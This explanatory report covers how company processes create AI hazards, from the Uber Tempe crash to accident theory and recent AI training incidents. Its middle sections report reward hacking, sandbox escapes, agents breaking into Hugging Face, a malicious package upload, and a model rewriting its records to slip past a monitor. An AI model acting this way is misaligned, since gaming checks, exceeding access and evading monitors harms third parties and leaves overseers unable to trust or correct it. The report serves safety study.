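# Organisational and Development-Process Hazards in AI Companies

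## What makes a company's way of working a hazard?

An AI system can become dangerous because of how a company makes it. Staff choose the training data and tasks, split the work between teams, decide when to release the system, and either pass on warnings or fail to. Researchers have looked for such causes in nuclear, spaceflight and transport accidents since the 1970s, and many of the ideas people now apply to AI companies come from those fields.

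On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

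### The Tempe crash

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept predicting that she was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as its designers intended, and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

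The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Contributing causes included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests. The rest were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people monitor a machine that seldom fails. The board attributed these failings at Uber to an inadequate safety culture.

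Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay because they feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for nothing. If the hardest braking they allowed could not prevent a collision once the second had passed, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's path with its system switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

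These choices left the operator as the main safeguard. Yet in September and October 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations handled a safety manager's duties while also running the tests. Each decision had a reason, but nobody had the sole task of assessing their combined effect.

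### The vocabulary of hazards

Engineers who study cases like this one use a small set of terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people affected cannot accept, such as injury, a breach of someone's systems or a false public assurance | Herzberg's death |
| Hazard | A state of a system that, in bad enough circumstances, leads to a loss | A car moving at 45 mph while its operator looks at a phone and its software holds back emergency braking |
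| Organisational hazard | A hazard that comes from how a company divides work, makes decisions or passes on information | Uber relied on one operator to brake in an emergency and seldom checked that operators were watching the road |
| Controller | A person, team or program that can act to keep some process within limits | The operator |
| Control action | What a controller does to the process, such as approving, pausing or stopping it | Pressing the brake |
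| Feedback | The information that comes back to a controller about the state of the process | The video of the operator, for a supervisor who watches it |
| Process model | What a controller believes about the process, which may be wrong or out of date | The software's prediction that Herzberg was a stationary object outside the car's path |

The same terms apply at every level of a company. The operator controlled the car, supervisors controlled the operators, and managers controlled how many operators each car carried. Supervisors could retrain or dismiss operators, both strong control actions, but had little feedback on when to do either.

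A loss can also be non-physical. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt this way of thinking to AI and define a loss as any case in which something of value to the people concerned is disregarded or violated. This matters for AI models because their harms often fall on privacy, fairness or trust, and people disagree about what is acceptable there, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss.

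### How a company makes a model

An AI company has to control how it makes and runs its models. The stages of this process make up the development lifecycle. Companies differ in who makes which decisions, but there is a usual arrangement.

AI development begins with staff gathering and filtering text, code and images from the web, licensed collections and the output of other models. Staff also prepare practice tasks for later training, as well as graders, which are the programs, models or people that score each attempt. Research teams make most of the decisions about data and tasks, lawyers advise on rights, and outside contractors often do the labelling.

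Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Executives usually decide how much computing power a large training run gets, and research leads decide most of the rest. One danger of reinforcement learning is reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training, or a score in a test, in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, if the reward depends on code passing a set of checks, a model may learn to alter the checks.

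The next stage is evaluation, which means testing, under set conditions, what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations measure usefulness, while others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Specialist teams design and run the evaluations, sometimes with outside testers, and decide what counts as a worrying result. They run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

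Employees often use a model for their own coding and research before its public release, and sometimes before its evaluation is complete. Research and engineering managers typically approve this internal use. This decision is easy to underrate because it involves no launch date or customer, but the model may already be acting on the company's own systems.

Release is the most visible decision, and senior executives normally make it with input from safety, legal and product staff. Several large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, to guide or limit the executives' decisions. After release, product and operations teams monitor how the model behaves and how people use it, and engineers update it. An update can reopen any of the earlier stages, so somebody has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

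Rismani and colleagues list the people who shape an AI system as data and model teams, responsible-AI analysts, product managers, executives, users and regulators. They criticise existing safety methods because most examine only one part at a time, such as the dataset, the model, or how far a user relies on its advice. In Tempe, that approach would have missed how the braking software and the staffing depended on each other. A reviewer of the software alone could have accepted the one-second braking delay by assuming that an alert human sat behind the wheel, while a reviewer of staffing could have accepted a single operator by assuming that the car would brake.

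### Four theories of organisational accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow came to believe that some systems are bound to have accidents. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) attributes this to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and nobody can quickly see. Tight coupling means that a process, once started, runs with little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures combine and spread faster than operators can make sense of them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be rare. On this view, adding safeguards is a doubtful remedy because each one makes the system more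 complex.

The psychologist James Reason argues in *Human error* (2000) that virtually all unsafe acts have causes that lie earlier in time and higher in the organisation. He calls the acts themselves active failures. At Chernobyl, for example, operators broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers have already put into the system, where they can go unnoticed until a local event triggers them. The decisions that create them may be mistakes but do not have to be. Reason compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes where the defences are weak, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In Tempe, the operator's phone use was the active failure, and the rule of one operator per car, which had been in place for about five months, was a latent condition.

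In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 to learn how sensible people come to accept a danger they have already noticed. Rubber O-rings sealed hot gas inside the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and NASA knew that the rings had been damaged on earlier flights. Engineers investigated each time and made repairs, such as using a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard fell a long way without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, but they lacked the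 data to persuade their managers.

Vaughan's theory also argues against a popular explanation of corporate wrongdoing, the "amoral calculator" who breaks a rule after weighing the profit against the penalty. People who do not see their conduct as deviant have no reason to fear a penalty for it. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed signs of careful weighing. Vaughan concedes that the evidence is limited, because researchers seldom observe such decisions being made and depend on what participants recall.

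The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so inspecting the parts cannot establish it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe accidents in which no component failed. As NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which the software treated as touchdown, shutting off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the specification had left out the signals. Uber's car fits the pattern because its software reported no fault during the trip and behaved as designed.

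Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the controllers in a system, from machines up to regulators, do not keep it within safe limits, often because feedback has stopped reaching them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of Walkerton, Ontario, where the government had closed a water-testing laboratory. The private firms that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries responsible. About 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. Leveson's theory is the basis of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a four-step method of looking for hazards in the interactions of people, organisations and machines.

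### Whether prevention is possible

The sharpest disagreement is between Perrow and Leveson's school. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system that is both complex and tightly coupled if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They accept that added safeguards can backfire, as in 1966, when a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they object that backup devices are the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify the design, or loosen the coupling so that people have time to react. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing every cause, as they do by putting lifeboats on a ship.

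Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of a more optimistic group of researchers, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Those researchers credited good safety records to shared priorities, thorough training and plenty of backup. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are fairly simple and loosely coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into separate sectors. On this point, Dulac and colleagues are closer to Perrow than their title suggests.

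Reason and Vaughan disagree less openly, but their theories imply different remedies. Reason thought an organisation could not avoid having latent conditions but could find and repair many of them before they did harm. Vaughan's account makes that harder to believe, because the people who would have to find a weakness may already regard it as normal. In her account, NASA found the O-ring problem repeatedly but came to accept it.

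The Tempe crash offers some support to both Perrow and Leveson. Two braking systems interfered with each other, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But before Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, its engineers removed the interference by moving their radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority. The crash also involved tight coupling, since only 1.2 seconds remained once the software had detected the danger. The decision to remove the second operator, however, stood for about five months, and Uber could have reversed it on any day. Company decisions usually leave far more time for correction than the machines they govern, so Perrow's pessimism seems less justified for the organisational part of an accident than for the technical part.

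Even when an accident can be prevented, prevention may not be likely. Dulac and colleagues modelled the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia and traced how budget cuts and launch pressure weakened NASA's safety work. Accidents usually happen some time after such cuts, so the cuts look harmless at first and managers feel free to make more.

### The hindsight objection

A serious objection is that the organisational conditions blamed for accidents also exist in companies that have had none. After any accident, an investigator can find a manager who approved something, a warning that nobody acted on and a budget that somebody cut, and can then call the whole thing an organisational failure. Dulac and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that actions that are reasonable while people are still working out what is going on can look like unacceptable mistakes later. The choice of theory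 adds to the problem, because an investigator who looks for latent conditions will find them. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025), the assumptions built into an accident model shape the analysis and so influence its results.

Anyone who blames an organisation should be able to name a decision, the information available to the people who made it, and an alternative they could realistically have chosen.

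Uber's removal of the second operator in September and October 2017 meets that standard. Decades of research had already established that people are poor at supervising reliable machines, and that year the NTSB had cited overreliance on automation in a crash at Williston, Florida. Uber also had its own warning, because it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It could have kept the second operator. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people in each car.

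The braking decisions are less clear-cut. Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operators met them routinely, its training course used motorised dummies to prepare for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the conflict with Volvo's system was real, and resolving it took work by two companies. None of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. Still, Uber could have driven more slowly until it had a solution. When it returned to the road, it kept to 25 mph, and at that speed it could do without the one-second delay with no rise in false alarms.

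The finding of an inadequate safety culture is the weakest of the three on its own. It isn't tied to a specific date or decision-maker, and it could be made about almost any company after a death. The supporting details give it substance, such as the missing safety plan and the video that supervisors rarely watched.

Even a claim that meets the standard does not show how often a practice leads to harm, because investigators come only after something has gone wrong. The Tempe findings are good evidence that Uber could have chosen differently, but they show little about how often such a choice ends in a death, because nobody has counted the test programmes that made the same cut in staff and never hurt anyone.

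## How do data and training practices put hazards into a model?

Uber's engineers wrote the one-second braking delay, and anyone who read the code could have found it. AI developers shape most of a model's behaviour indirectly, through training, so a mistake in a practice task can produce behaviour that nobody chose. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of such mistakes in their own training.

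### From a faulty task to a habit

Each reinforcement learning task has an environment, which consists of the grader and the files, tools and practice websites that the model can use. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a task that required a model to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site had no function for setting the time. The model searched its surroundings, gained control over parts of the machine that its designers had not meant it to access, changed the time from there, and received a reward.

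Because the model cannot finish such a task as its designers intended, it tries other approaches over many attempts, and one of them works. The grader checks only the result, so it gives that attempt a high score. The training program then adjusts the model to make everything it did in that attempt more likely, including the search for a way around the obstacle. The adjustment changes the whole model, so this search can become a habit that recurs when a tool fails or a file is missing, in training or in use.

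A task that the model cannot complete even by cheating teaches it less than one it can complete only by cheating, because every attempt scores the same and training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers can also see the problem in the records, where every score is zero. When cheating works, the score rises as the model gets better at it. Since the score is the main feedback researchers get about a task, they grow more confident that the model is learning the intended work.

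### What OpenAI found in its own training

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave a spreadsheet task to an agent (a model that works through a task on its own using tools). OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because it relied on files on Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried and failed to get online through a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file. That note was the first post on an improvised message board, and agents built a similar one before the break-in.

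In a different task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. A flaw in the set-up let the agent access the hidden copy directly. It submitted that copy unchanged, and the reward reinforced the cheating.

OpenAI found these cases by reviewing past training and evaluation runs, including the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces as it works). Cheating of this kind had increased over the training runs behind the models involved in the break-in. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment outside the task. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed at a roughly constant rate in a contributing run, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI detected the break-in on 19 July and reviewed the runs as part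 of the investigation that followed, so it recognised the pattern at least ten weeks after the spreadsheet task.

OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks. It says some remain because unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult, at the scale of its training runs, to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. It also notes that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to say which shortcuts count as cheating.

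Faults like these can spread even when staff are watching the training run. In a 2025 post on monitoring models' reasoning, OpenAI described programming tasks in which an agent had to make software tests pass. During training, the agent found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all the training environments before staff noticed.

Faulty tasks may not explain the rise in probing during one run, since the model was also becoming more capable. Separate evidence about what agents do when they are stuck comes from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that tests whether a model can write a working attack on a software flaw. Its creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to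 come up there as a solved one.

Some of that gap may exist because agents work longer on hard tasks, not because the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that agents used the message board more when it allowed them more reasoning. No one has shown that all 198 tasks are impossible, but this matters less for finding hazards, because an agent that cannot solve a task is in the same position whether the task is broken or too hard for it.

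Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI brought in after the break-in, also described the agents as seeking a score and did not find a longer-term scheme. This fits OpenAI's account of its training.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several of the company's own training errors. In February, staff training Claude Mythos Preview saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned the behaviour, and changed the training environments. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company did not detect a tendency to cheat until late in training.

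By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet and repair them. An automated review flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and asked the people who had made each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could go back into training. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults, including rewarding cheating and setting tasks that did not work.

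Anthropic found that human reviewers working under the new arrangements had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left the faulty environments in training for longer.

A separate error produced no odd behaviour for staff to notice. Investigators can learn from a model's chain of thought only if training has not taught the model to make it look good, so developers try to keep it hidden from the code that scores the model's work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the scoring code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks. These attempts involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted across at least three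 models. Anthropic is uncertain how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

In its August post, Anthropic described what appears to be the same problem and traced it to several misconfigurations, but did not say there when the error began or what first revealed it. The February error, which made the model write strange notes, set training back three days, while this one had no visible symptom and lasted for several models. OpenAI's August review would have been much less useful if its models had learned to tidy up their reasoning in this way.

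Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) argues that an earlier, much smaller error of the same type in Opus 4.6 should have prompted Anthropic to rework its process. It estimates that one person could have noticed the later error in a few hours and built a fairly reliable check in about two weeks. It suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that every environment hid the chain of thought. It also acknowledges that Anthropic did not rest much of its safety case on reading chains of thought, so the lapse may be weak evidence of how carefully the company handles the parts it considers central.

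### Does rewarded cheating make a model dangerous?

To test whether cheating in training, such as copying an answer, can lead a model to attack another company, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked internal and outside systems to complete its tasks. It also tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

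In a September follow-up, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack to measure the effect. The model it had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

This is the best evidence that faulty tasks can create a hazard, because the comparison holds most other things constant. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where faulty tasks are mixed with many sound ones. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of the incidents it has studied.

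In September, Anthropic investigated an incident in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during an outside partner's cybersecurity test. The model had repeatedly reasoned that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic looked for the origin of this reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of training attempts, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These attempts clustered in computer tasks where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. Faulty tasks therefore brought out the behaviour, but it became less common as training went on. If training had simply rewarded the behaviour until it became a habit, it should have become more common.

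### Older research on data and maintenance

Faults also enter a model through the data that staff collect and label. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West African countries and the United States about high-stakes uses such as cancer detection and loan decisions. They use "data cascades" to mean compounding events in which a data problem causes harm later in development or use.

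Sambasivan and colleagues reported a 92% prevalence of data cascades, which they described as invisible, delayed and often avoidable. They blamed the habit of valuing work on models above work on data. The figure comes from interviews with practitioners, so it does not measure the share of datasets that are faulty or of projects that fail.

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted and now extends to new kinds of data. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), another interview study, looks beyond source datasets to data that models generate, judgments that models make about other models' work, and information that agents receive while working. It cites research showing that models used as graders have their own biases, and that training a model on its own output degrades it. It also cites interviews by Qian and colleagues with ten dataset practitioners at one organisation,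 who called quality a priority but had no shared definition of it and often judged it by ad hoc inspection.

The software around a model can also deteriorate. Technical debt is the future work a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution. Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning systems commonly incur very large maintenance costs from such debt. Their list of causes includes configuration problems, dependence on data that may change, and undeclared consumers, which are other programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. The debt is hard to notice because each part may still appear to work.

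Eleven years later, Anthropic's account of its training software fits that description closely. While tracing how the chain of thought had reached the scoring code, staff found other problems, which they attributed to messy code that had built up over time. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues were mainly concerned with maintenance costs, but Anthropic's error may have altered how several models reason.

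### How much a spot check can find

Suppose 500 of a developer's 100,000 training tasks (0.5%) are faulty, and a reviewer checks 200 tasks picked at random. Each has a 99.5% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 200 are sound is about 0.995^200, or 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance that the reviewer finds at least one faulty task.

Finding one faulty task still leaves 499. Finding none proves little, because even if 1,500 tasks were faulty, a check of this size would find no faults about one time in 20. Checking 600 tasks would raise the chance of finding at least one fault from 63% to 95%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses half of them, the 63% chance falls to 39%.

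The same arithmetic supports Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic. Redwood estimated in its essay that checking 100 random samples of what the scoring code received would probably have exposed the error that affected 8% of attempts, if the reviewer knew what to look for. If the samples were representative, there was a more than 99.9% chance that at least one would be affected. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a check of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one.

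Spot checks therefore catch common faults well but are nearly useless against rare ones, so developers need an automatic test for those. For this case, Redwood Research proposed changing only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and checking whether the score changes. A program can repeat this across a great many attempts.

### What a company can choose

OpenAI is right that nobody can inspect every task by hand in a very large training run, so some faults are unavoidable. But that doesn't determine how many faults a company should accept, because the company decides how many tasks to make, how fast to put them into use and how many people to assign to check them. Anthropic's freeze in April shows that a developer can stop adding tasks until its reviewers catch up.

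A company also chooses how to assign responsibility. It can name a person who must confirm that every environment hides the chain of thought, and it can require reviewers to give a reason whenever they dismiss a warning. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

A stop rule sets in advance the level of bad behaviour that will halt a training run. Without one, staff are prone to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. Anthropic's three-day rollback shows that halting a run and rolling it back is practical when staff act early. After the break-in, OpenAI said it would set thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, and correcting it before the next run.

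In the clearest case of a choice, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. For the second, Anthropic left those tasks out, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and added a penalty for unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between runs, and which employees found much more usable.

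Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model saved partway through training and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how badly a model bends evidence to justify carrying on, the median score was 2 for that copy and 4 for the released Mythos 5. The decision was less obviously wrong when Anthropic made it, since the known difference in safety was small and the difference in usefulness was large. Still, the company had already trained a realistic alternative.

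Other parts of the problem, such as proving that a task is possible, are beyond current techniques, whoever is in charge. A designer can keep a worked solution, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each cybersecurity challenge is solvable in principle. But this is harder to prove for tasks at the limit of what anyone can do, and a task that worked last week can break when a file moves or a network connection closes.

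Automatic monitoring has limits too. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic cheats, that part caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. The misses included a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader, another model, accepted it. In another test, Anthropic let Mythos Preview see the monitor's reasoning and rewrite records of its cheating up to 50 times, and about 40% of the cheats dropped below the level for a severe warning. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. Anthropic also checks environments before training, but it had never measured how many faults that check caught or missed.

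Developers also cannot yet predict which mild cheating will lead to worse behaviour. Anthropic saw mild cheating while training Mythos Preview and was concerned about it, but when it first let its own staff use the model, it could not tell how the cheating would carry over to real work.

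## How does dividing the work among teams create hazards?

No single team can make a modern model, so managers divide the work. Each time they do, information can get lost or a duty can go unassigned. Redwood Research guessed that nobody was responsible for checking all of Anthropic's training environments, and every large developer runs the same risk.

### Three ways a boundary fails

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations building products that use machine learning. Most interviewees were data scientists, who build the models, or software engineers, who build most of the rest of the product.

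Assumptions can get lost when one team hands work to another. At one organisation, the product team and the model team had different ideas of what inputs the model would receive, and they discovered this late in the project after much back and forth. Another participant gave several labelling companies the same unclear instructions, and the companies disagreed widely on the labels. Teams often passed on their expectations by word of mouth, so the people collecting data did not always know what it was for. A model team in this position has a wrong process model and may get no feedback to correct it.

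A shared service can also have many users but nobody responsible for its safety. At five of the organisations, model teams relied on databases shared by several teams. One participant described rows of data with up to 10,000 features (recorded properties, such as a customer's age) and said of the other teams, "They just dump features there." Model teams struggled to learn what the features meant or who could explain them. Other teams also changed data sources without warning. A change that is harmless to the team making it may spoil a model that team has never heard of. People and agents can also use a shared service in ways its owners never intended. For example, OpenAI's agents turned a service for supplying software packages into a message board.

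Each team can meet its own target and the combined product can still be unsafe. Several model teams told Nahar and colleagues that their responsibility ended once they had delivered a model and tested its accuracy. Yet several product teams had no plan for testing the whole product with the model in it. Some companies left that testing to an existing quality department that had never tested a machine-learning product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations in the study collected any data on how their products performed in use.

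Rismani and colleagues give the example of a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. In their hypothetical scenario, an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who trusts the model too much or misreads a warning could still make a fatal misdiagnosis.

The interviews show how boundaries between teams fail, but they do not show how often this happens. Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited most participants from outside the largest technology companies, which tended to have clearer processes and responsibilities. At several organisations they could interview only one person. Participants mostly described delays, rework and poor models, so it is an inference that these problems could lead to a serious loss.

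Rismani and colleagues also found one of these gaps when they applied PHASE, their adaptation of STPA to AI, to the sepsis model, an automatic insulin system and text-to-image generators. Feedback was commonly missing between teams responsible for different parts of development. Model developers often train on a dataset that another group made, with no way to report problems to its creators. Each team that uses the data then has to find the faults for itself, whereas a report from one team could get them corrected at the source for everyone.

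Three case studies cannot show how common this is, and the analysts may have found missing feedback partly because STPA directs them to look for it. But Nahar and colleagues did not use STPA, and they heard much the same from model teams that had no direct contact with the people who understood their data.

### Conway's law

Melvin Conway's *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the best-known account of how teams shape what they build, argues that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure. Two groups must agree on how to connect their parts of a system if those parts have to work together, and otherwise have nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the system therefore resembles a diagram of who talked to whom.

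In one of Conway's examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Choosing the teams already rules out some designs, because the people who would have to work together on them have no way to do so. Hiring more people makes this worse. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Managers have to restrict communication so that people can get work done, and the design then reflects those restrictions.

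*Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because, as Conway recalls, he had not proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it, and the software engineer Fred Brooks later named the idea "Conway's law". In a footnote to the article, Conway conceded that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation.

Conway's argument concerns the connections that designers intended, but many hazards come from unintended ones. For example, Uber's radars and Volvo's interfered with each other although nobody had designed them to communicate. A company that arranges its teams around the intended connections may have no channel for discussing the others.

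### What Microsoft's records showed

Forty years after Conway's article, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested whether the organisation behind a piece of software predicts its faults. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled program files that made up Microsoft's Windows Vista, with more than 50 million lines of code between them. From the record of code changes and the company's management structure, they calculated eight measures for each file:

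- the number of current employees who had edited it
- the number of former employees who had edited it
- the total number of edits
- how far down the hierarchy one could find a manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits
- the share of the wider division that worked under that manager
- the share of the file's editors who worked under that manager
- the share of edits that came from the division that owned the file or, if it had no owner, from the division that edited it most
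- the number of divisions that had each made more than 10% of the edits.

They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the files and used it to predict which of the remaining third would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the files the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of the failure-prone files (its recall). They then compared the organisational measures with five sets of more traditional measures across all the files.

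| Measures used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage (how much of the code the tests ran) | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures did best on both counts. Test coverage came close on precision but missed almost half of the failure-prone files.

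The organisational model's lead over the code churn model is harder to interpret because both include the number of edits. Some of the organisational model's success may therefore come from how often the code changed rather than who changed it. The study also does not show that scattered ownership causes failures. A component's difficulty may both attract engineers from many divisions and make it fail more often.

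Nagappan and colleagues also measured how much experience carried over between versions. On average, 31 engineers worked on a file inherited from an earlier version of Windows, and only two of them had worked on it for Windows Server 2003, the previous release. The other 29 relied on documents, colleagues or the code itself to learn why earlier engineers had built it as they did.

The findings probably apply best to the ordinary software around a model, such as graders, test environments and the code that passes data between them. This software has owners and a record of edits, and the code that exposed the chain of thought at Anthropic was software of this kind. Nagappan and colleagues estimated that a team of 30 engineers with three levels of management is large enough for their measures to work. But all their data came from one product at one company, and they warned against assuming the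 results would hold elsewhere.

The findings apply less well to the model itself. Training adjusts a single set of numbers using data and tasks from many teams, so a fault in the model's behaviour can't be traced to a particular file or owner. The study also counted software failures of every kind, most of which were harmless. A developer could still try the method on its training environments. Anthropic, for instance, could check whether the environments it flagged as faulty during its April freeze had more authors, or more authors who had since left, than the others.

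### Duties without authority

One remedy for gaps between teams is to appoint people who review the work of all of them. Many technology companies have responsible-AI staff, who check products for unfairness, invasions of privacy and other harms. Interviews suggest that these staff are often responsible for finding problems but lack the authority to get them fixed.

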